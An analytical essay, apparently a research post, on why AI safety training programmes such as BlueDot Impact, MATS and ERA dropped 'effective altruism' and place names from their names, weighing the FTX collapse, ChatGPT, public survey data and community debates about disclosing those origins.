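| March 2020 | Effective Altruism Foundation and Foundational Research Institute to Center on Long-Term Risk | "Effective Altruism" (in public) | Different work; confusing names |
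| June 2022 to April 2023 | Chicago School of Existential Risk to Existential Risk Laboratory | "Chicago School" | None known |
| 25 August 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism (legal entity) to Effective Ventures Foundation | "Effective Altruism" (in law) | Confusing name; more projects |
| **11 November 2022** | **FTX files for bankruptcy** | | |
| By 13 December 2022 | EA Cambridge's course team to BlueDot Impact | "EA", "Cambridge" | Team and people surveyed preferred the new name |
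| 13 December 2022 | CERI Fellowship to ERA | "Cambridge" | Confusing name; different applicants |
| June to October 2023 | SERI MATS to MATS | "Stanford", "Existential Risks" | None known |
| 14 November 2023 | London Effective Altruism Hub to Arcadia Impact | "London", "Effective Altruism" | None known |
| By 4 April 2024 | Swiss Existential Risk Initiative to Pivotal Research | "Swiss", "Existential Risk" | Work no longer only in Switzerland |
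| 8 May 2024 | Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC to Meridian Impact CIC | "Cambridge", "Effective Altruism" | None known |

All seven training organizations in the table dropped a place name, but not all of them dropped "effective altruism", and not all dropped "existential risk". This suggests that many had outgrown being a local group, as Pivotal's organizers said they had. But a name like "Pivotal" replaces every word of the old one, so we can't tell which words the organizers most wanted to drop.

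Arcadia and Meridian are the exceptions to this account. When they changed their names, they stayed in London and Cambridge, kept doing much the same work, and did not leave a parent organization. Concern about the words "effective altruism" is therefore a more plausible motive for them than for the others, although Meridian may just have wanted to stop sharing a name with the student group.

### What the dates cannot settle

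The London, Swiss and Cambridge organizations changed their names between one year and eighteen months after FTX collapsed. They may have been reacting to the scandal, but slowly. London EA Hub kept its name through the first year, when the scandal was freshest. But a small organization may put off the work of changing its name, and the London company changed its name in autumn 2023, when Bankman-Fried's trial put the scandal back in the news.

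OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In the months when effective altruism was getting its worst publicity, AI was attracting people who had never paid attention to it before. Either development could have persuaded an organizer to choose a more neutral name. Both came before all the later name changes, so the dates alone can't separate their effects.

Despite BlueDot's early search for a name, FTX's collapse may have removed any remaining doubts about launching without "effective altruism" in it. The founders announced their choice within weeks of the collapse, but their talks with the other BlueDot show that they were already serious about this name.

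The movement's vocabulary could also have been a liability before FTX failed. In September 2022, a critic in Salon (2022) argued that many people would object to the ideas behind longtermism, so its supporters had a marketing problem and had to consider which definition of the word would spread best. A forum post from the end of August was titled *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*. If organizers shared such doubts, they had a reason unrelated to Bankman-Fried to avoid the movement's terms.

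### Alexander and MacAskill on "long-termism"

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (April 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander advised effective altruists to talk less about the distant future, because the disasters they feared could happen within their own lifetimes. He cited a report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Yet many discussions of AI risk began by asking people to care as much about their descendants in the year 30,000 as about themselves. He thought it more persuasive to say that AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

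Alexander also argued that longtermists would rarely act differently from thoughtful people with shorter horizons. As an exception, he imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and preventing a nuclear war that had a 1 per cent chance of killing all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living would be indifferent, but a longtermist would prevent the war, because extinction would also stop later generations from being born. Alexander doubted that anyone would face this choice, since nobody can end a billion people's poverty with certainty.

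He thought philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so. With everyone else, he preferred to start from existential risk, because listeners could then argue about whether the danger was real without first accepting a controversial moral view. He was not criticizing the name "effective altruism". He mentioned the FTX Future Fund twice, once as an example of longtermist branding and once as a funder of projects to prevent pandemics in the next 10 or 30 years.

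William MacAskill replied a few months later, around the time he published his book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*. He wanted to promote the ideas of longtermism and existential risk and see which appealed to which people. He reported that Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated public and found similar reactions to both. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did noticeably better than "existential risk". When people rated how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last. MacAskill had also noticed that many people on Twitter hated the idea of AI risk and associated it with technology executives or doomsday cults.

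He mainly objected that people should promote their goals rather than particular means, since the best means may change. Someone who cuts down on meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens. Similarly, someone who starts working on AI risk only out of fear of AI may lose interest if progress slows, and might even want to speed AI up if they come to think that it will probably go well and could greatly lengthen their life. One reader answered that people must accept the arguments about AI risk to work on it anyway, so asking them to accept longtermism first could only make recruitment harder.

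Both men wanted to keep using "existential risk", and neither discussed what to call a training programme. But their exchange shows that, months before FTX collapsed, prominent effective altruists were already considering how audiences would respond to the terms they used.

### Zabel's advice to recruiters

Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's community-building team, applied the argument to recruitment. According to Companies House, she was also one of the people who controlled the Centre for Effective Altruism's legal entity from July 2019 to February 2022. In *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), she published a lightly edited memo that she had written for a retreat in July 2022, and said it was her own view, not Open Philanthropy's official position.

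Zabel argued that effective altruists who wanted to reduce existential risk should emphasize that risk and transformative technology more when recruiting, and effective altruism and longtermism less. Most of them had come to the problem through moral philosophy, so they introduced others to it the same way. But people could see that a disaster in the next few decades would be terrible without the philosophy. She suspected that the usual approach was losing capable people who found it too utilitarian, too abstract or just not to their taste.

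She asked readers to imagine waking up in 2022 with no memory of the movement and then learning about the danger. She thought they would probably try to convince people that it was large and near, without first teaching them a general theory of doing good. The case for this approach had grown stronger over the previous decade, because AI had advanced visibly, more respected people were worried about it, and COVID-19 had shown how badly institutions could handle a disaster. When she published the memo in 2023, she added that progress in AI now seemed to her more important than all the other reasons.

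Some of her reasons were about fairness to other people. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce newcomers to a general movement for doing good while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. Some members who worked on poverty or animal welfare also felt that the attention to existential risk was harming their reputations, so separate brands could help both them and the people working on existential risk.

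Zabel did not mention FTX. She came closest to an argument about reputation when she remarked that effective altruism's public relations advantage over existential risk had shrunk over the past year and might have disappeared. It is unclear whether she wrote this before or after FTX collapsed. She opposed abandoning the terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism", but suggested moving a moderate share of recruitment away from them for a few years. The projects she wanted to see included courses, organizations and events about existential risk or AI safety.

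This advice supports dropping the effective altruist label but keeping the existential-risk one. An organizer who followed it closely might have replaced "EA Cambridge" with a name about existential risk, but would have had no reason to change "Swiss Existential Risk Initiative" except to remove the word "Swiss". Of the new names, only ERA's and the Chicago laboratory's referred to existential risk. BlueDot, Arcadia, Meridian and Pivotal chose names that did not mention the problem they worked on.

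Some replies to Zabel were closer to what the programmes eventually did. David Nash thought more people were interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a whole, especially among experienced professionals. Jaime Sevilla thought "existential risk" had unnecessary baggage of its own. He preferred to talk about global catastrophic risk and compare the costs and benefits of preventing it, which requires no assumptions about humanity's distant future.

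A reader called Arepo objected that Zabel used "existential risk" for two different things. An organizer might recruit people by saying that they and their families could die, then neglect nuclear wars or pandemics that would kill 90 per cent of humanity, because those would leave survivors. Arepo thought recruiters should either work on these lesser disasters too or say plainly which problems they cared about. ERA's change from a broad existential risk fellowship to one openly about AI fits the second suggestion.

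Other readers defended the older approach. Ollie Base suggested that if the movement had stopped explaining its principles in the early 2010s and just told people that good charities were very effective, it might have taken much longer to identify AI as a priority. Nick Laing thought movements lasted because they had a deep philosophy, and that people who joined out of alarm would soon drift away. Jelle Donders feared that a group built around one danger would become dogmatic and stop asking whether something else mattered more. In reply to Zabel's point about honesty, another reader said it could also be dishonest to recruit people with arguments that the recruiters did not find the most convincing.

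Base said he voiced his disagreement partly because people had a financial reason not to criticize a funder in public. The same incentive makes it hard to know how much influence Zabel had. She said she often referred people to the memo, so some grantees may have read it long before June 2023, but none of the organizers is known to have cited it.

One commenter, Vanessa, was the kind of person Zabel hoped to reach. She had made preventing existential risk from AI her life's mission, but she was not a longtermist and was unsure whether she was an effective altruist. She mainly worried that she, her children and everyone she knew might die. She planned to recruit anyone talented and willing to work on the problem, even if they just found the mathematics interesting.

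### What the public thought of the terms

Effective altruists had little public evidence on this question until November 2024, when Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies. In each, researchers asked adults to rate ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", and weighted the answers to represent the population.

The first study showed about 1,400 Americans either a moderate or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. For AI, the moderate version was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less. But pandemic preparedness was about equally popular either way, even though its controversial version mentioned "the destruction of humanity", so people do not always react badly to talk of extinction.

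In the second study, the researchers divided about 2,100 Americans into three groups: 690 rated terms such as "effective altruism" with no explanation, 696 rated descriptions without the terms, and 710 saw both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and more people chose it as their least preferred idea than any other. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was one of the more popular terms. People liked the term "existential risk reduction" more than "longtermism", which supports Alexander's view.

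The third study showed about 1,200 British adults both the names and the descriptions. AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, with pandemic preparedness close behind. Effective altruism scored slightly lower, about the same as effective giving (5.65). Longtermism scored lowest, at 4.75. The researchers estimated that about 78 per cent of people would choose AI safety over longtermism, and 51 per cent would choose it over global catastrophic risk reduction.

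Before publishing the results, the researchers set up prediction markets on six of the comparisons, and the markets got four wrong. For example, traders gave a 67 per cent chance that the British public would like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction. People who follow these subjects closely were evidently poor judges of how the terms sounded to everyone else, so organizers who relied on their own impressions could easily have been wrong too.

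AI safety's good result is surprising because AI came last among the risks in the earlier tests. Perhaps ChatGPT made people take the subject more seriously. But the questions also differed. The earlier one was about government preparation for a risk, and the later one was about whether people liked a field that makes AI safe, which is easier to approve of.

The researchers warned against relying much on these results. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, and another description of longtermism might have done better. Each person also rated several ideas and may have compared them, whereas an applicant usually sees one name at a time.

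### Applicants and the public

A training programme does not need most adults to like its name. MATS turned away most of its applicants in summer 2023, so a name that strongly attracted a few hundred suitable people would have served it better than one that millions mildly approved of. Effective altruists had already thought about their careers, and some were ready to move to another city for a stipend. A programme that dropped their vocabulary risked becoming harder for them to find. This is presumably why several organizers kept advertising on the EA Forum and mentioned their programmes' old names there.

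Likely applicants also know more about the movement than the average person. Only 1 or 2 per cent of American adults have really heard of effective altruism, but *Pulse 2024*, an earlier Rethink Priorities survey report, suggested that awareness at elite American universities might average more than 10 per cent. Students at those universities are more likely to associate the name with a particular group of people on campus, whom they may like or dislike.

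People can also like an idea without wanting to spend a summer on it. In the British study, participants liked pandemic preparedness almost as much as AI safety but were much less interested in learning more about it. Rethink Priorities planned to show people realistic advertisements and measure whether they wanted to sign up, which would be a better guide for recruiters.

The studies also tested descriptive terms, and most of the new names aren't descriptive. We don't know how the public would rate "Meridian" or "Arcadia", or whether a student would be more likely to click on them. Nobody dislikes these names in advance, but the organizers have to explain what their organizations do.

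The 2024 studies came too late to guide the programmes, but earlier private studies might have guided them. Rethink Priorities said in its Manifund funding proposal, *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, that it had tested names for organizations and projects and that more than 80 per cent of its work was private. BlueDot surveyed people about its name, but no training programme is known to have commissioned such a test.

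### Effective altruism's reputation after FTX

Most people never connected effective altruism with FTX, because they had not heard of both. Surveys from the months after the collapse, collected in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), found that only about 1 per cent of Americans who were aware of effective altruism mentioned FTX when asked about the movement. Those who knew about both had a much lower opinion of effective altruism, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate.

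The student survey is more relevant to training programmes. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities found 233 students who had heard of effective altruism, and 13 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, organizers of university groups rated their worry about how other students saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect from it.

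These results count against the idea that the scandal was driving students away. But the researchers asked students what effective altruism meant and where they had heard of it. As one reader pointed out, a student could answer both questions without mentioning FTX and still think less of the movement because of it. The students also answered before Bankman-Fried's trial.

The damage was greater among effective altruists themselves. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the community before and after the collapse, 43 per cent gave a lower score afterwards and 4 per cent a higher one. More than 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Satisfaction had not recovered a year later. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported an average of 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 just after the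 crisis.

Organizers belonged to this disappointed group, and some may have wanted a new name for themselves, regardless of what applicants thought. They may also have overestimated how much outsiders cared about FTX, because they had heard about little else for months. In either case, FTX could have influenced a name change even if it hardly affected recruitment.

Later surveys found little change in public awareness. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, from late 2023, estimated that about 3 per cent of Americans had heard of effective altruism, or 1 per cent by a stricter test, and found no dramatic increase since May 2022. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and got similar figures. In that survey, 12 per cent claimed to know the term, but 8 per cent claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

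Among the people in the 2025 survey who had actually heard of effective altruism, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per cent negatively. Among those who passed the stricter test of awareness, people who also knew about FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for people who did not. FTX may have caused this difference, but people who follow financial news may also have other reasons to dislike effective altruism. Awareness of FTX had fallen by three percentage points since the previous summer, to 16 per cent.

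The Centre for Effective Altruism has since tried to improve the movement's image. In *Building Sustainable Momentum*, its report on 2025, the Centre admitted that this work had not yet had much effect outside the movement, though it saw signs that the brand had stabilized for other reasons. "Stabilized" implies an earlier decline, so at least some of the movement's leaders believed its name had lost value.

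Donors may have given organizers a more practical reason to drop the old names. The 2023 collection reported, based on conversations with fundraisers for Effective Ventures' projects, that a few significant donors had become more cautious about funding efforts to build the effective altruism movement, while others were giving more to replace FTX's money. Its best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. An organization that taught AI safety might therefore have found it easier to raise money as an AI safety organization than as an effective altruist one, although the training programmes' main funder was willing to support both.

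None of these surveys covered the outsiders a training programme most needs to convince, such as senior AI researchers, university departments and government employers. The 2023 collection included claims that people in policy had been "unusually spooked by FTX". When a reader asked whether anyone planned to survey AI researchers or technology workers in San Francisco, the reply was that no such plans were known, although there were various theories about how AI safety projects should present themselves to the AI community. A programme can lose a mentor or partner because one cautious person dislikes its name, and a survey of the general public would not detect that.

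## How did participants, effective altruists and outside critics read the changes?

Effective altruists argued about the changes far more than anyone else. The few participants who have written about the courses hardly mention the movement, so they may not have known or cared about the connection. Outside critics on the left and the right have attacked effective altruism's influence on AI policy, but they do not seem to have been interested in the training programmes' new names.

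### Participants

No known published survey covers whether graduates knew that effective altruists had started their programme, or whether they minded. The evidence is a handful of personal accounts written for other purposes.

The blogger z0u took BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course in late 2024, after leaving a job to study the subject. The first three sessions covered how developers train AI models, real cases of models going wrong, and imagined catastrophes. In one exercise, the group considered what would happen if someone suddenly released an AI agent with human-level abilities. Afterwards, z0u's estimate of the chance of "doom" rose from 10 to 50 per cent. In the account, z0u praises the other participants and never mentions effective altruism. The danger itself persuaded z0u, apparently without any moral philosophy, which is close to what Zabel had recommended in her memo.

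Mjreard, an effective altruist who writes about the movement, had a different impression. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, he reported several encounters with BlueDot graduates who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. He blamed a summary reading that discussed discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before it reached what he considered the real risks. BlueDot ran several courses and revised them, so both accounts may be accurate, though neither shows what a typical graduate learned.

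The staff biographies on MATS's website are better evidence of who the courses reached. Eight employees mention taking BlueDot's courses, including a former analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and a computer scientist who had lived off-grid in Vermont for seven years. None of the eight mentions effective altruism by name, although one found AI safety through 80,000 Hours. Six other employees mention the movement but not BlueDot. This suggests that BlueDot reached people whom effective altruism groups had missed, but short professional biographies leave out a lot, and the people MATS hired aren't a representative sample of BlueDot's graduates.

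Effective altruism remains a way into AI safety, and a newcomer to the field could still find it worthwhile to attend an event with the old name. Madeleine L collected career advice mainly from one-to-one meetings at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference, in September 2026 (*Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, 2026).

### Honesty and the fear of drift

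Some effective altruists thought separate AI safety organizations were more honest. A former manager of grants to local groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism recalled that, from 2018 to 2021, the Centre judged those grants mainly by whether group members had gone on to promising jobs. Organizers who gave career advice therefore had a reason to push people towards the jobs the Centre valued. The former manager thought anyone whose real aim was to recruit for AI safety should do so openly. This reasoning favors organizations like BlueDot, whose applicants know the subject in advance.

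Mjreard had heard the argument and was not convinced. He thought effective altruists should want people to do the most good, which does not always mean working on AI. One person might do more good by helping animals, and another might find a mistake in the case for AI safety. A programme built on the assumption that people should work on AI gives them less opportunity to find this out.

Mjreard illustrated what could be lost with an example he said he had fictionalized, a weekend retreat run by a local effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name but kept the same causes. He expected about 70 per cent of the guests to be vegetarian, but only three or four of 25 were. A talk about earning money in order to give it away got polite nods and a few offended looks. Nearly everything else was about AI. The example isn't evidence about any particular group, but it explains his worry that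 a new name brings in new people, who gradually change what the group is for.

A commenter described three ways in which this could happen to an organization that seeks influence in order to prevent extinction:

- It keeps gathering influence and never decides that the time has come to use it.
- It hires outsiders for their expertise, its original staff leave, and it ends up with influence but no wish to use it against extinction.
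- Its staff want respect, which they once earned from other effective altruists by reducing existential risk, but now earn from people who value other things.

The commenter guessed that the third was the most common. Mjreard thought all three were happening and made each other worse, though he did not consider the situation a crisis.

The renamed programmes only partly support his view. ERA dropped "existential catastrophe" from its stated aim, as he might have predicted. But BlueDot now says it wants to protect humanity, which is blunter than its earlier talk of pressing problems. A programme can therefore drop effective altruism's name and most of its causes and still be concerned about extinction.

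### The dispute over hidden affiliation

Many people who share the movement's ideas, or work for organizations it created, call themselves "EA-adjacent" instead of effective altruists. By April 2023, the habit was familiar enough that the Centre's staff posted *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now*, an April Fools' joke about renaming the EA Forum.

Two years later, Mjreard made a serious complaint about it in *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*. When asked about effective altruism, two senior people at the AI company Anthropic had answered as if they barely knew it, although both had close personal ties to its leaders. Mjreard found this evasive and self-defeating, but he did not call the answers lies, and he allowed that the interviewer might have quoted them unfairly. One reader replied that one of the two was hardly hiding her connection, since she displayed her Giving What We Can membership on her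 website.

Mjreard thought people could leave the movement quietly, stop using the forum, never mention the movement again and talk about AI safety in ordinary terms. He objected only when they dodged a direct question. By this standard, the training programmes did nothing wrong when they changed their names. MATS told applicants its former name, and no organizer of a renamed programme is known to have denied the connection when asked.

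He blamed the evasiveness on the shock of FTX's collapse. People who had built their lives around the movement assumed that everyone else blamed them, when most outsiders barely knew it existed. The surveys of students and the public support him on the second point. His readers suggested several other reasons:

- One had withdrawn before the collapse, because the movement's leaders had brushed aside a complaint about racism.
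- The same reader compared effective altruists to liberal Episcopalians who avoid saying "Christian" to someone who has only met Mormons.
- Another thought people wanted to seem objective, since nobody trusts a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win.
- Someone who had discovered the movement well after FTX refused the label because it suggested a person who reads a lot of blog posts and works in technology or finance.

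One reader recalled that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes avoided the label even before 2020. Four of the seven renamed training organizations began in England, where a preference for neutral names may have predated the scandal. Another admitted distancing themselves from the movement for reasons that included status, future jobs and protecting their organization, and could not tell which mattered most. The programmes' organizers may have had the same difficulty, so even a sincere explanation of a new name could be incomplete.

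The best argument against quietly dropping the effective altruist label is that, as Mjreard noted, each departure makes it more embarrassing for those who keep it. A commenter on another post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, thought that people's caution after FTX had added to the damage the scandal did to the movement's name, and that others suffered for it. A training programme could therefore gain from a new name while making things harder for a student group that still uses the old one.

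### Credit for local groups

Others cared more about who had done the early work than about the label. In spring 2025, an organizer who had started in a university effective altruism group complained on the forum that people who wanted to set up a local AI safety course were repeatedly asked, "Why not just send people to Bluedot?" The organizer admired BlueDot but thought this advice discouraged the kind of group that had produced it. BlueDot had grown out of EA Cambridge, and a former director of EA Switzerland had come up with the idea for the Swiss initiative that became Pivotal. In France, a student group had started ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps.

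There were also practical reasons to want more groups. That March, BlueDot was accepting 47 per cent of applicants to its governance course and 28 per cent of those to its alignment course. The organizer had met rejected applicants who seemed very promising. According to the post, a BlueDot staff member had said the same and added that some good applicants were bad at written applications.

Erwan replied that he agreed with much of this. He wrote that BlueDot was "still a tiny 6-person team" and would benefit from a rival. A researcher was less persuaded, arguing that AI safety is mostly not a local problem and that newcomers could read BlueDot's materials anywhere.

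The organizer's argument depends on people knowing this history. If the successful projects leave out their origins, as BlueDot's website does, the groups that remain have a weaker case for funding. The organizer did not accuse anyone of hiding anything.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps its name

While the training programmes were changing their names, the Centre's board was looking for a new chief executive and was open to a different direction. Zach, the chief executive it chose, decided against one. In *Stewardship*, he and his chief of staff, Oscar, ruled out "winding down, breaking up or renaming the organization" and said the Centre would not become an AI organization either. They thought the movement had let its critics define it by failing to defend itself. They also wanted effective altruists to be able to work elsewhere without having to "hide or disguise their ideas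 or associations".

This would remove one reason for neutral names, but progress has been slow. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, wanted seven by the end of the year and finished with three. The movement's damaged image made hiring harder because some candidates were nervous about the job. The number of people taking part in CEA's programmes still grew by 20 to 25 per cent, so the name had not stopped it from recruiting participants.

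The Centre also reported, partly from anecdotes, that members were more willing to admit their affiliation. One job candidate had avoided anything that would put "EA" on her CV until she read the Centre's 2025 April Fools' post, in which it pretended to renounce effective altruism while changing nothing else. She felt embarrassed and applied. The former grants manager was more critical of the Centre's strategy, and thought the movement had lost people's trust because of FTX and could not restore it with better publicity.

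### Critics of the movement's recruitment

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the most detailed accusation of concealment, in the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. Drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, she argued that effective altruism had always talked to the public about malaria nets and global poverty while its committed members worked on existential risk from AI. Her evidence was mostly old forum posts. In 2011, for example, an influential member approved of a careers group that talked about "lives saved" in public and left existential risk for "hardcore members". In 2015, Scott Alexander agreed that the movement should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public.

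These quotations show that some prominent members wanted to keep AI in the background. They are weaker evidence for Weiss-Blatt's further claim that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits. Much of her evidence is effective altruists objecting to the practice, and she also quotes a 2019 guide that told organizers to mention a range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked.

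Weiss-Blatt was writing about the movement in general and did not discuss the training programmes' names. Her accusation that the movement lures people in with malaria nets does not fit the programmes well, because students who join a course called AI Safety Fundamentals know it is about AI. If anything, the programmes did the reverse. They advertised AI and said little about effective altruism, so they could instead be accused of concealing their ties to it.

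Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, is closer to the subject. It describes MATS and ARENA, another training programme, as funded by "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors". It mainly warns that researchers who share funders, offices, friends and partners may mistake their common assumptions for truth. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

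The Transformer article does not discuss name changes, and a new name would not address its criticism, because the donors and friendships would stay the same. Outside reviewers and more varied funding would do more to address it. Transformer discloses that it has the same main funder as MATS, so the criticism came from within the network it described.

On the right, From the New World's *The past and future of AI safety* objected to the names of policy groups, not those of training programmes. It complained that groups drawn from and funded by the effective altruist community had "nonpartisan and official-sounding names", and gave the Center for AI Policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety as examples. A former head of the Center for AI Policy is now a research manager at MATS, a training programme. The policy groups' names at least describe their work. The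 same critic could make a stronger complaint about "Meridian" or "Arcadia", which don't indicate what the organizations do.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused the campaign group Humans First of posing as a popular movement. According to the article, two employees of the Center for AI Safety founded the group without publicizing that they worked there, and the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The article also called the group a vehicle for censorship, with much less evidence. The article was not about a training programme, but it shows how a hostile reporter can turn an undisclosed connection into a story.

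### The political attacks of 2026

In September 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration's online campaign for AI cast effective altruists as the enemy. The administration accused them of spreading fear of "doom". The administration's critics replied that the accusation was a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

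Other conservative reports focused on funding. At Fox News, Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, presented Coefficient Giving as an effective altruist funder, even though it had changed its name less than a year earlier. Crozier (2026) used quotation marks to question the groups' independence in the title *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. His targets apparently included fellows of the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI, so his report came closest to criticizing a fellowship.

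A student newspaper at Stanford, where SERI began, also published criticism. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged that a network of charities, campaign groups and political committees had planned to win public support for slowing AI down. The allegation was about lobbying, not courses or summer fellowships.

Other critics accused the movement of nearly the opposite. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and power. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The movement is large enough to include some saboteurs of the industry and some apologists for it, though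 the same person can't easily be both.

All these writers focus on the movement's power, money or ideas, and none focuses on a training programme's new name. Their attacks came at least two years after the programmes changed their names, so they can't explain those decisions. The attacks have probably made organizers gladder that they made the change, since a course with "effective altruism" in its title would now be an easy target for both sides.

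### What an applicant would learn today

A fair way to test the concealment charge is to check what applicants can learn from a programme's own public pages. They need to know the programme's purpose, and they may also want to know who started it and who funds it.

All the programmes make their purpose clear to anyone who joins. BlueDot Impact says on its "About us" page that too few people are working to make AI go well, and that it wants to help more people do so full-time. ERA says it works to help make the transition to advanced AI safe. MATS expects applicants to be strongly motivated to contribute to AI safety.

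The organizations are less open about their origins. BlueDot's page leaves out effective altruism, EA Cambridge and its donors. It links to a podcast in which Erwan explains how BlueDot started, but the episode runs more than two and a half hours, and few applicants are likely to listen to it all. BlueDot is more relaxed about the movement on its own podcast, BlueDot Stories, as the notes to the Kidd episode show.

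MATS does not mention effective altruism in its programme description, but its staff biographies mention it several times, and MATS publishes a list of its donations. ERA's staff biographies do not mention the movement, though ERA acknowledges that it once covered more than AI. Its list of former research managers includes Erwan, so an applicant could trace the connection to BlueDot. Arcadia is the most direct, since it tells job-seekers that the movement inspired its work.

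The strongest reply to the charge is that none of this is secret. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a public forum post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, lists MATS and BlueDot as grantees alongside the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. The old names appear on the same forum and in company records.

This is a good answer to the claim that the programmes deceive people, but a weaker one to the complaint that they could say more. Applicants can look up a connection only if they suspect one, and the posts explaining it are on a site for people who already know the movement. The information also matters more than it did in 2022. Someone who hopes to work for the American government, for instance, might reasonably want to know that officials have attacked the movement their course came from. BlueDot could disclose the connection by adding a sentence about EA Cambridge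 and Coefficient Giving to the history on its website.
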